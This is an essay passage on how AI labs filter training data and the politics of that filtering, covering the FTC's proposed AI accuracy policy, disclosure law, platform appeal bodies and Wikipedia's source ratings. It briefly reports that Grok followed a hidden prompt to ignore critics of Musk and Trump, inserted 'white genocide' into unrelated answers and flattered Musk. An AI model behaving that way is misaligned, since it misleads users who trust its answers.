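A year later, the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices, proposed applying similar ideas to every company that sells AI to the public. In a second executive order, in December 2025, Trump had told the agency to address the subject. The FTC (2026) announced its proposed policy statement on July 1, after a 2-0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

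Since the 1980s the commission has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains how the proposal extends this test to chatbots. AI companies advertise their products as accurate and helpful. The commission quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Users believe the advertising, and more than 90 percent of them don't check the answers. If a company then trains its model to pursue some other goal without telling users, it has misled them about what they are using.

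The company's motive does not matter. Ordinary errors, such as hallucinations, do not create liability because they come from the limits of the technology, not a hidden goal. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the goal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

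Suppose a lab advertises its chatbot as objective but has secretly removed the posts of wind farm opponents from its training data. The commission's reasoning would probably cover this even if everything the chatbot wrote was true, because the lab had a purpose that its users did not know about. Musk's plan is a harder case because he announced it publicly, but he did so in a June 2025 post on X that someone opening Grok today would not see.

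Up to this point, the theory and a rule against inauthentic speech both target concealment and allow openly held opinions. A lab could train its model only on party newspapers as long as it told its users.

### Who would decide what is accurate

The commission can't show that a lab steered its model away from accuracy without first knowing what the accurate answer would have been. That is easy to establish for the date of a council meeting, but the commission would have to take a side to decide the merits of the wind farm.

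Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no unaltered model to use as a comparison. A model fresh from pretraining reflects patterns in its text, not facts about the world, and is of little use until developers have made many choices about how it should behave. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and security, similarly argues that accusations of bias require a neutral baseline, which general-purpose models lack. It argues that regulators would do better to assess specific uses. A tool that sorts job applications can at least be compared with a standard for sorting them well. The lack of a neutral baseline also makes neutrality of effect hard to define for a training corpus.

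The three groups also ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, which promise to report the truth and which readers rely on. An agency that made a newspaper either change its editorial practices or print a notice of its ideology would cause an outrage. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, accuse the government of trying to become "the arbiter of truth". Berin Szóka, the president of the think tank TechFreedom, compares chatbots with encyclopedias and cable news channels, which have promised fairness for years without the commission checking whether they delivered it. RCFP (2025), which defends press freedom, recalls that people petitioned the commission two decades ago to investigate Fox News.

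This complaint also comes from outside the left. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the commission that a patchwork of state AI laws would burden companies. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Purnell and Thierer warn against "algorithmic speech policing at the federal level".

Any administration with this power would face questions on which its own position is disputed. EFF and its co-signers point out that the US Centers for Disease Control now rejects the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although a World Health Organization committee concluded that they do not after reviewing 31 studies and five meta-analyses. A chatbot trained mainly on medical journals would give the committee's answer. Under the proposal, a commission that shared the CDC's view could accuse the chatbot's lab of suppressing accuracy.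 A later commission with different politics could do the same to a lab whose model's answers cast doubt on mainstream climate science, and the three groups write that they would oppose that too.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by TechFreedom, is more sympathetic to the commission's aims, though his objections are more damaging to its evidence. He agrees that motive is irrelevant and that fine print is not enough. But he objects that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, which consumers don't take literally, and that the commission cites no survey of what users expect. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the training. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, adds that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived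 consumer.

Sayyed also finds the proposal one-sided. Its examples of hidden goals include "equity", the correction of "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts refusals of unlawful content and limits for cybersecurity. But an undisclosed safety rule also keeps a user from getting what she asked for. He thinks the exemptions may be good policy, but the commission would need evidence that people expect the exempted kind of steering and not the other.

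The critics are right that the commission should not judge contested answers, but its basic point about concealment still holds if it drops the word "accuracy". Sayyed would limit the theory to claims that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to or "avoided specified data". A lab's claim about its filtering rule fits this description well. If a lab announces that it removes only secretly controlled networks and never selects text for its political view, but its engineers quietly block one party's blogs, the commission could use the blocklist to prove the announcement false without judging the blogs. Even the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that says one thing and secretly builds another.

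A lab that says nothing about its filters does not risk being penalized for false claims about them. Enforcement against false claims therefore works only if something else gets labs to describe their filters.

### What disclosure rules could reveal about a filter

American law limits what the government can make a company disclose. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, officials can generally require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law could probably require model cards and system prompts on this basis, and perhaps the sources of training data. They do not think a law could make a company announce that it had put ideology before accuracy, because that would force the company to adopt the government's opinion of its work. They quote a legal analysis by Sokhansanj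 and Arnold, who consider laws on training data easier to defend when they require facts such as sources than when they require "assessments of possible bias".

System prompts are the easiest of these to disclose, since the text already exists. The three groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Publishing Grok's prompt would have exposed its instruction to ignore certain critics of Musk and Trump, but no prompt shows what a lab removed from its training data.

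Rules about training data are more promising, although a general description doesn't reveal much. SpaceXAI's summary for the European Union mentions filters and deduplication, which every large lab uses. To find out whether the filters had removed one side of the wind farm dispute, a reader would need the list of blocked sites, the quality classifier's training examples, and a count of what each step removed.

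xAI's objection to California's law on training data, AB 2013, was that secrecy is what makes datasets valuable. That argument is fairly strong for the text a lab keeps, which may have cost it a great deal to collect and clean. It is much weaker for the text a lab throws away. A competitor that saw xAI's blocklist would learn which sites to avoid but would not get xAI's corpus. The operators of the Pravda network would learn something too, namely which of their addresses no longer worked, but they could replace those addresses whether or not the list was public.

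The most useful figure would be the share of authentic posts that a filter removed from each side of a dispute. Producing it requires deciding which posts are authentic and which side each one takes. Those judgments are close to the assessments of bias that Sokhansanj and Arnold consider hard to defend as a legal requirement. A US law could therefore more easily compel a lab to publish its blocklist than the figures the blogger would need to judge whether the filter treats her side fairly. A lab could still publish both voluntarily.

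### Pressure without a binding rule

If the commission adopted the FTC's proposal, it would be a policy statement, not a law. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. A company could ignore it and argue its case in court. But an investigation is expensive, and the commission admits in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". A cautious company will therefore avoid anything the commission might consider biased.

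The commission also uses the proposal against state governments. Colorado has revised its AI law, which from January 2027 will cover automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The FTC argues that the law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. Sayyed answers that a company could obey Colorado and tell its users what it had changed, which is what the commission wants. He seems right that the two laws would not then conflict. In practice, though, a developer now faces threats from Colorado if it leaves its model alone and from the FTC if it changes the model without a prominent notice.

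Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this kind of influence jawboning, the use of official speech to make private companies do what the government could not lawfully order. They expect the administration to apply its standard unequally. Grok once brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and after another update it praised Musk unrealistically, yet they know of no federal action against xAI. By contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because in the same post Trump complained mainly that Anthropic was trying to impose its terms of service on the military, which is unrelated to how Claude answers political questions. Still, a company reading the post may not separate the two complaints.

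Filters make it particularly easy for a lab to give in to government pressure. When Facebook removed claims about the origin of the coronavirus, partly to satisfy the White House, millions of people could see that the posts were gone. A lab that wanted to please an administration could add 50 websites to its blocklist in an afternoon, and no reader or author would notice.

The courts offer limited help. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court considered "backdoor" government efforts to censor speech. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026), the case turned on standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show a harm that the court can trace to the defendant and remedy. The decision set a high bar for such challenges without approving the pressure, and three justices dissented. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the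 court was less forgiving of officials who had used "guidance letters" to apply pressure. An FTC policy statement somewhat resembles a guidance letter, so a lab that could show it had been threatened might have a good case.

The blogger would have a weak case. She would have to discover that a lab had removed her post, then show that it did so because of pressure from an official and not because her page was short or badly punctuated. The lab would have the evidence and, having just given in to the government, little reason to share it.

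### Why the right to choose does not settle the matter

Labs can reasonably claim a legal right to choose their training text. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how to arrange them. The government may not intervene to correct what it considers an unfair balance or, in a passage that RCFP quotes, to pursue "its own conception of speech nirvana". EFF and its co-signers say this principle also protects the choice of training data.

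The court has not gone that far. Sayyed notes that *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training, and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice when a platform leaves its removals to a language model. Her question matters for training filters. An engineer who puts a website on a blocklist makes a choice much like an editor's, but this is harder to say of a classifier that scores billions of pages nobody reads, particularly if another model supplied the labels it learned from.

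Even if the courts eventually protect all of it, the ruling would only stop the government from interfering. It would not show that the lab had chosen well. A restaurant critic has the right to praise his brother's restaurant without mentioning that they are brothers, and no official may stop him or rewrite the review. Readers who find out will still stop trusting him, even if they don't think the food is bad, because he gave them no way to discount his judgment.

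A lab that secretly removes one side of an argument is in a similar position, except that its readers are less likely to find out. The wind farm's opponents cannot appeal to the First Amendment, because it restricts the government, not private companies. They would not be much better off if the FTC took over the decision, since they would then depend on who had won the last presidential election. Any reason for them to accept the filter will have to come from how the lab makes and explains its decisions.

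## Appeals, public reasons and transparency reports on platforms and Wikipedia

Social media companies have faced demands to explain their removals for much longer than AI labs have. In May 2018 a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for how companies should report the number of posts they take down and accounts they suspend, notify the users affected, and handle appeals.

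Benton's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarises principles under which a company publishes how many posts it removed and how many accounts it suspended. The company also tells all users what it forbids and tells each affected user why it acted. That user can then appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. The published numbers are for the public, who can't tell from one case whether the platform often makes mistakes.

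The Santa Clara Principles have no legal force. About a dozen large companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, endorsed them without having to prove that they complied. Campaigners could only embarrass the laggards with public rankings. The report on a later consultation about the principles mentions one such ranking, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Who Has Your Back?*

### What European law requires

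The European Union made much of this compulsory through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts, the law or rule it applied, how it used software in the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send a copy of each statement to a public database. Readers can use the database to count removals, but they can't judge whether a removal was justified because the copies leave out the post itself.

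The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which isn't allowed to decide the complaint by software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform kept it up. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 such complaints. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid, typically because they didn't concern an earlier report. It therefore approved 1 percent of all these complaints, or 11 percent of the valid ones.

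A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions. These are the results for cases in which it saw the content:

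| What the user disputed | Decisions | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove content | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, 72 percent of the total, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate from 59 to 88 percent. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) put the rate at more than three-quarters for an earlier period, probably counting defaults too. A default victory has little effect, because nobody has examined the case and the centre's decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms often don't carry out even decisions on the merits. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech obtained more than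 1,000 reviewed decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

### What a reversal rate can show

People bring disputes when they expect to win, and some are good at choosing them, so the 59 percent doesn't show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. The three organisations supplied over a third of the cases the centre reviewed and won 68 percent of theirs. They had picked posts they believed broke the rules, so we can learn little from their success about the posts they passed over.

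Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them by mistake. If 50 authors appeal and 30 of them are right, a perfect reviewer will reverse 60 percent of the appealed decisions. If 500 authors appeal, including all 150 whose posts were removed by mistake, the same reviewer will reverse 30 percent. The platform's error rate is 15 percent in both cases. To measure it, someone has to check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

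The number of successful appeals is more informative than the rate, because each one is at least a mistake that somebody found. But a platform could keep that number low by making appeals hard to file, and an AI lab could do the same by never telling authors about its filter.

Even a random sample shows only whether the platform followed its rule. Appeals Centre Europe mostly applies the platform's own rules, so a similar body might well have upheld removals under Facebook's ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made.

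### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, published in January 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content a day the previous month, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily. Kaplan was announcing looser rules and had a reason to stress excessive removal, but the estimate also reflected poorly on Meta. Later in 2025 the company reported that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct, which is close to the low end of his estimated range of error.

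By comparison, Meta restored on appeal about 5 percent of the COVID-19 posts it removed between 2020 and 2022. The figures cover different years and kinds of post, so the difference between them doesn't measure uncorrected mistakes. But one would expect a gap in that direction if many people never appeal, or if some appeals go unread.

None of these figures shows whose posts Meta wrongly removed, or whether one political side lost more than the other. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta publishes counts of its activity around elections, such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of how well its enforcement works or where it fails.

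### The Oversight Board's powers and record

The Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to let a platform's users appeal to an outside body. Meta set it up and pays for it, but its members decide cases independently. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It can reject recommendations about its rules, but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board asks about a post. It is encouraging that a question was enough to get these posts restored, but it also suggests that nobody at Meta had properly reviewed the cases until then.

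The Board issues so few rulings that it has to influence other cases through its recommendations. One recommendation concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta had removed posts that used the word for people on its list of dangerous individuals, and it accounted for more removals than any other word. After Meta followed the Board's advice and relaxed the ban, the Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5 percent higher. The news also changed over that time, so the new rule may not explain the whole increase. The fault the Board found in the ban was much the same as the one in C4's list of banned words.

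The Board puts the share of its recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on or describes as existing practice at 74 percent. Its more detailed count is less impressive:

| Status of recommendations, August 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta implemented it | 60 |
| Published evidence shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
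| Meta reports that it has done it, without published evidence | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

Outsiders can therefore confirm that Meta at least partly followed about a third of the recommendations. Meta also counts some of the others as complete. After the pandemic, the Board asked Meta to publish how often each government agency had requested the removal of health misinformation, and how often Meta had agreed. Those figures would have helped the public judge the pressure behind the ban on claims about the coronavirus's origin. Meta marked the recommendation "complete" in an appendix on its progress in late 2025, where it pointed to its existing reports and a selection of case studies but conceded that it didn't highlight every such request.

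Meta has made more progress on telling users about government involvement. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says the company now notifies nearly everyone whose content it restricts for breaking local law. This is an improvement for users who would otherwise have blamed an algorithm for the restriction.

The Board's dependence on Meta's money is a more basic difficulty. In May 2026 Rooprai and Singh reported for Reuters that the company had added $13 million to fund the Board through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, stresses that the money goes into an irrevocable trust. Meta can't take it back to punish a ruling, but it can decline to pay more. Before that agreement, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's budget and told members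 it might stop funding it after 2028. Cases from Meta had also slowed. The Board may still rule fairly, but people who lose their appeals will wonder whether its need for Meta's funding affected the decision.

Meta's Oversight Board itself admitted to frustrations after five years, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* found that few people were satisfied with the result. Still, the Board has made Meta give public reasons for rules it used to change privately. No AI lab's filter has faced a comparable review.

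### Appeals against the removal of an influence operation

Facebook removes an influence operation by disabling its accounts and pages. Users can't appeal this to the Oversight Board, because its charter lets them bring cases about posts but not about banned accounts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Board's first decision on a disabled account, and the Board could take the case only because Meta referred it. The account's owner had posted a journalist's face behind a bullseye, and the Board upheld the ban.

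More than 750 people sent comments on that case, most of them about their own accounts. Many wrote that they had never learned why Meta banned them, or that software seemed to have handled their appeals. People who complain aren't a fair sample of people who lose accounts, and some had probably broken the rules. But the Oversight Board took the complaints seriously enough to set out what a banned user should be told, including the rule applied, the reasons for the ban, the role of automation, and any government request.

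European law formally offers more, since its duty to give reasons exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk but not political deception. In practice, Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but received the content in fewer than 150 of them. The centre requests the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but a post proves little when the rule is about behavior. A reviewer would need the login records, or at least a summary of them, and platforms are reluctant to share details that might help operators avoid detection.

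Rules about behavior do catch the wrong people. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reported that Instagram took down the main account of No Kings on October 17, 2026, during nationwide protests the movement had organised against Donald Trump. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and its owners couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the removal.

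Meta apologised and said that accounts that post, share or comment very often can trigger its automated systems. The organisers answered that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous day. Meta then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports both explanations and lists other mistaken restrictions on critics of Trump and his allies. Legum suspects favouritism, but a list of mistakes affecting one side can't establish it, because Meta may have made similar mistakes with Trump's supporters. Meta hasn't published the figures that would settle the question.

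No Kings got its account back the same day because millions of people knew about it. The Oversight Board thought Meta's safeguards should have caught the mistake, and asked why the movement wasn't in a programme that guarantees important civic accounts a human review. Such a programme would help a national movement more than it would help three residents who had organised a meeting about turbines.

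### What Twitter's archive let outsiders check

Twitter came closer than Facebook to publishing its evidence. In October 2018 it opened a public archive with more than ten million tweets from accounts that it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and to Iran. By the end of 2021 the archive contained over 200 million tweets from operations in 17 countries. Anyone could download the tweets and study what the operators said, when they posted and whom they imitated.

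The archive didn't include the login and device records that had led Twitter to each account, so researchers could describe an operation in detail but had to trust Twitter about which accounts belonged to it. Twitter sometimes got this wrong. In 2019 it announced that it had mistaken 228 accounts for Russian ones and now linked them to Venezuela. Researchers who had already analysed them as Russian had no way to notice the error.

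In November 2017 Congress published a list of 2,752 accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian trolls, and reporters at Motherboard, a technology site, soon traced one to an ordinary American man. Publishing the list made the error much easier to find, but it also made Twitter's false accusation against him public. The people on Hamilton 68's secret list waited more than five years to learn they were on it.

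In the archive, Twitter replaced the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers with codes, and gave the real names only to researchers who applied. This protected people Twitter might have listed by mistake, but it also kept them from recognising themselves. A private notice to each account's owner would have told them they were listed without exposing them publicly. Twitter ended its fully public releases in December 2021 and planned to share later data with approved researchers. That arrangement lapsed after Elon Musk bought the company.

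Websites are an easier case for an AI lab than personal accounts, because a list of blocked sites usually names publications rather than private individuals, and site owners can search it for their own addresses.

### How Wikipedia rejects a source

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of several hundred publications whose reliability they have repeatedly argued about. It is the closest precedent for a filter that excludes whole sites from a body of text. Ratings run from "generally reliable" to "generally unreliable". Below these are deprecated sources, which trigger a warning when an editor tries to cite them, and blacklisted sites, which Wikipedia's software blocks editors from linking to.

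The Daily Mail, a popular British tabloid, was the first source that Wikipedia's editors deprecated. In January 2017 an editor proposed on a public noticeboard that Wikipedia generally stop citing it. This started a "request for comment", a discussion that anyone can join and that normally lasts about a month. Supporters pointed to the paper's record of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and that other tabloids were no better.

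In February a group of editors who hadn't taken part in the discussion closed it. Closers are supposed to weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's policies, not just count votes, and to explain the result in public. They found a consensus for the proposal. They answered the objection that the Mail is sometimes right by saying that a better source will usually exist in those cases. They accepted that editors might still cite the Mail on its own history, or cite its older articles, and left such exceptions to common sense.

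The Mail called the decision politically motivated. It had no special right of appeal, but any editor who thinks closers misread a discussion can ask other editors to review the closure, and anyone can propose a new discussion if the evidence changes. Editors debated the Mail again and upheld the decision in early 2019. Both debates are still online, so readers who think the decision was unfair can see which examples persuaded people.

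This is a much better public record than Meta provides when it removes a network. The editors who proposed the restriction didn't decide whether it was adopted, the evidence was open to challenge, and the result could change. Editors can also rate a source differently by subject, and they trust Fox News less on politics and science than on other topics.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's political tilt

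Critics object to the people behind the procedure. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, called in 2025 for the site to abolish its source blacklists. He argues that they exclude conservative and religious outlets and so determine in advance which views an article can present. That October, Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and cited the site's source ratings as evidence of left-wing bias.

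Editors reply that they rate how accurate a publication is and whether it corrects its errors, not its politics, and that their list also rejects left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. They add that "blacklist" is the wrong word for most of the list, because an unreliable source can still be cited for its own opinions. The foundation says that volunteers, not its staff, decide what Wikipedia's articles contain.

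Research partly supports the critics. In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found a moderate but systematic preference for liberal news outlets in the English edition's citations, which remained after they accounted for the outlets' factual reliability. This counts against the editors' reply, though the reliability scores came from a rating site whose judgments can also be disputed. The finding is also about citations in articles, which depend on much more than the list.

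Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. The Wikipedia articles leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank in articles that editors had revised many times. Open argument may correct some of the slant if people from both sides take part. David Rozado, in a 2024 study for the conservative Manhattan Institute, found that Wikipedia articles tended to describe right-leaning public figures more negatively than left-leaning ones. Measuring tone can't establish whether a negative description is slanted or deserved.

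None of these studies establishes that the decision on the Daily Mail was wrong, but they make it reasonable for a conservative to ask who took part in it. A few dozen volunteers, mostly under pseudonyms, can settle a source's standing for all of English Wikipedia, and nobody chose them to represent its readers. If nearly all of them share an outlook, the result may only reflect that outlook, even if the procedure is fair. A lab that used a similar procedure would need to recruit people who disagree with one another rather than rely on whoever volunteers.

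Public deliberation also exposes participants. In August 2025 the Republican representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace opened an inquiry into organised attempts to bias Wikipedia articles, and asked the Wikimedia Foundation for details identifying editors Wikipedia had disciplined. Congress may have good reason to ask about foreign manipulation, but volunteers who expect a subpoena may avoid disputes about a powerful newspaper. A lab can publish its reasons for a decision without naming everyone who argued for it.

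A lab should be more wary of copying the list. Editors made it to decide which sources can support statements of fact in an encyclopedia. They can reject the Daily Mail as a source and still write about its campaigns, columnists and readers. A lab that blocked the site would lose the columns and the readers' comments under them. An opinion column that is useless as evidence about wind turbines may still be good evidence of what people think about them.

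## What the cases share, and a procedure for AI labs

Wikipedia's editors debate in public before they reject a newspaper as a source. The engineers who built C4 removed about 30 million pages using a word list that someone else had written. The table compares these decisions with the others, including two that a lab might make about Russian and Chinese text.

| Case | Who decides | Test | Typical error | Who can contest it |
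|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Facebook | Deception, from account records | Removing real people's activity along with fake accounts | Account owners, but only to Facebook |
| Hamilton 68 | A think tank | Likeness to pro-Russian accounts | Counting sincere Americans as part of a Russian network | Nobody, because the list was secret |
| Hunter Biden laptop story | Twitter and Facebook | Suspected hacking | Taking a likeness to an earlier hack as evidence | The newspaper, by protesting publicly |
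| Man-made virus claims | Facebook, advised by health bodies | Falsity | Treating an open question as settled | Users, who could dispute a removal but not the rule |
| Pravda network | A lab that blocks it | Deception, from server and ownership records | Missing new addresses | Anyone, because much of the evidence is public |
| Chinese state-scripted news | A lab that removes it | Hidden authorship, inferred from wording | Removing people who quote the text or agree with it | Nobody, unless the lab tells them |
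| Banned words and quality classifiers | Engineers | Offensive words, or likeness to good examples | Removing some groups' writing more often | Nobody, because authors don't know |
| Rewriting the corpus | Elon Musk and Grok | Falsity, as Grok judges it | Overwriting sincere claims | Nobody, if the corpus is private |
| US federal AI policy | Agencies and the FTC | Accuracy and political view | Giving an official answer to a contested question | Companies, in court |
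| Wikipedia's source list | Volunteer editors | Reliability | Reflecting an outlook the editors share | Any editor, in public |

Only the federal government named a political view in its test, giving DEI as an example of dogma. The others tested for something that sounds apolitical, but their mistakes made the results political. Those mistakes depended largely on the evidence available, and an AI lab often has even less evidence than the makers of Hamilton 68 had.

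### Signs that a filter has crossed the line

The clearest sign is that the people applying a rule have to decide whether a claim is true. A lab can check for this by giving the same 100 cases to reviewers who disagree about the politics. If they reach the same verdict on 95, the rule probably depends on facts about who is speaking. If supporters of the wind farm would remove 60 of the documents and opponents 20, the rule depends on what reviewers think of the wind farm. Judging claims is sometimes acceptable, and hardly anyone would object if a lab dropped pages that recommend drinking bleach. But the lab would then be removing pages because they are false, and it would have to say so and show that the question is settled, which Facebook could not do for the origin of the coronavirus.

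A filter is also suspect if the lab would leave the same conduct alone when the other side did it. A colleague can guard against this by disguising the names, countries and subjects in the evidence before reviewers see it, so that they can't tell whether Moscow or Kyiv runs the sites. This helps only with cases that reach the reviewers. A lab that pays people to look for Russian networks and nobody to look for American ones can judge every case fairly and still remove mostly Russian networks. The lab should publish where it looked, even if there are good reasons to look harder at Russia.

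Some filters remove real people's writing because it agrees with a planted message. Every filter loses some authentic text, so a loss alone is little evidence that a filter selects by opinion. A useful test is whether the filter would have kept a person's writing if she had held the opposite view. A search for the Pravda network's claims would remove what the retired teacher in Lyon wrote because of what she believes, whereas a minimum page length would treat her writing the same whatever she believed.

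The last sign is that the lab could not publish its reason for a rule. It may have to protect an informant, but it can nearly always publish the reason itself, such as that one company secretly runs twelve newspapers. It could hardly publish that a minister had complained or that its owner disliked a site. A rule with a publishable reason can still be a bad one, though. Facebook openly announced its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made.

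### A procedure, applied to one news site

A lab could avoid many of these errors with a procedure whose parts platforms, auditors and Wikipedia's editors have mostly tried already. Suppose a researcher tells a lab about the Aldmoor Courier, a website that calls itself the independent newspaper of the district where the wind farm would stand. The site opposes the wind farm. The lab's crawl contains 5,000 of its pages:

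- 3,800 articles that also appear on eleven other sites, under a different reporter's name on each
- 900 reports on council meetings by a freelance journalist
- 300 letters from readers

The researcher believes that a public relations firm working for a gas company secretly runs all twelve sites.

The lab should have written its rule before the tip arrived. The rule might exclude articles from outlets that one operator secretly controls and presents as independent of each other, whatever the articles claim. If the Courier's "About" page named the firm, the lab would keep the site, however one-sided it was. In 2021, Facebook removed Querdenken's accounts under a policy that it had not yet added to its published standards, which shows why a lab should set its rule in advance. A fixed rule goes out of date, and operators will read it for gaps. The lab can amend it, but should log each change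 publicly and apply it only from the next corpus.

Next the lab needs evidence that each site deceives its readers, and the site's opinions don't count. VIGINUM's work on the Pravda network is the model for this. The Courier shares a server with the eleven other sites, but this proves little, because the same web designer also built sites for a bakery and a church choir and put them on that server. The company register is better evidence, because it lists a director of the public relations firm as the owner of all twelve sites. The reporters' portraits are also stock photographs. A more careful operator would have left no such evidence, so this standard will miss the most skilled deceivers. It also makes the lab dependent on outside investigators, who choose which sites to investigate.

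The lab should then choose the mildest remedy that ends the deception. It can keep the journalist's reports and the readers' letters, much as Meta's current policy lets uninvolved people stay when Meta removes a fake administrator. It could drop all 3,800 articles, or keep one copy of each with a label naming the firm. If the lab has a document in which the gas company made the same arguments under its own name at the planning inquiry, dropping the articles loses no argument. If the arguments appeared nowhere else, a labelled copy would be better. The rule has to list such options in advance, because Twitter's hacked-materials rule left no room for the milder step that Yoel Roth wanted. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to sort the Courier's pages, and some of the letters may be fake.

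The lab also has to check how much authentic text its filters remove from each side. This check should cover every filter, including the quality classifier. Suppose the lab collects 2,000 posts from opponents of the wind farm and 2,000 from supporters, all by people whose identity it can confirm. It runs them through the filters, which remove 60 of the opponents' posts (3 percent) and 20 of the supporters' (1 percent). The 95 percent margin of error on the gap is

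1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

so the true gap probably lies between 1.1 and 2.9 points. With only 200 posts from each side, the margin would be about 2.7 points, and the gap could be chance. Gururangan and colleagues did something similar with school newspapers. The hard part is labelling, since the language models that Ceron and colleagues used missed many left-leaning articles. Speakers at a planning inquiry declare which side they are on, which avoids that problem, but they probably write more carefully than the average commenter.

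The lab then publishes the exclusion, following the precedent of Wikipedia's source list. In the entry, it would name the twelve sites, give the reason, cite the company register, and state that the letters and council reports remain. A public list can accuse people wrongly, as Congress's list of Russian trolls did, so the lab should write to each site's owner a month before publishing. It should never list private individuals.

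Labs now publish far less than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", without explaining what the classifiers detect. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. Neither passage mentions political text. Anthropic identifies its crawler, so the Courier's owner could see from the server's records that it had visited, but couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept any pages.

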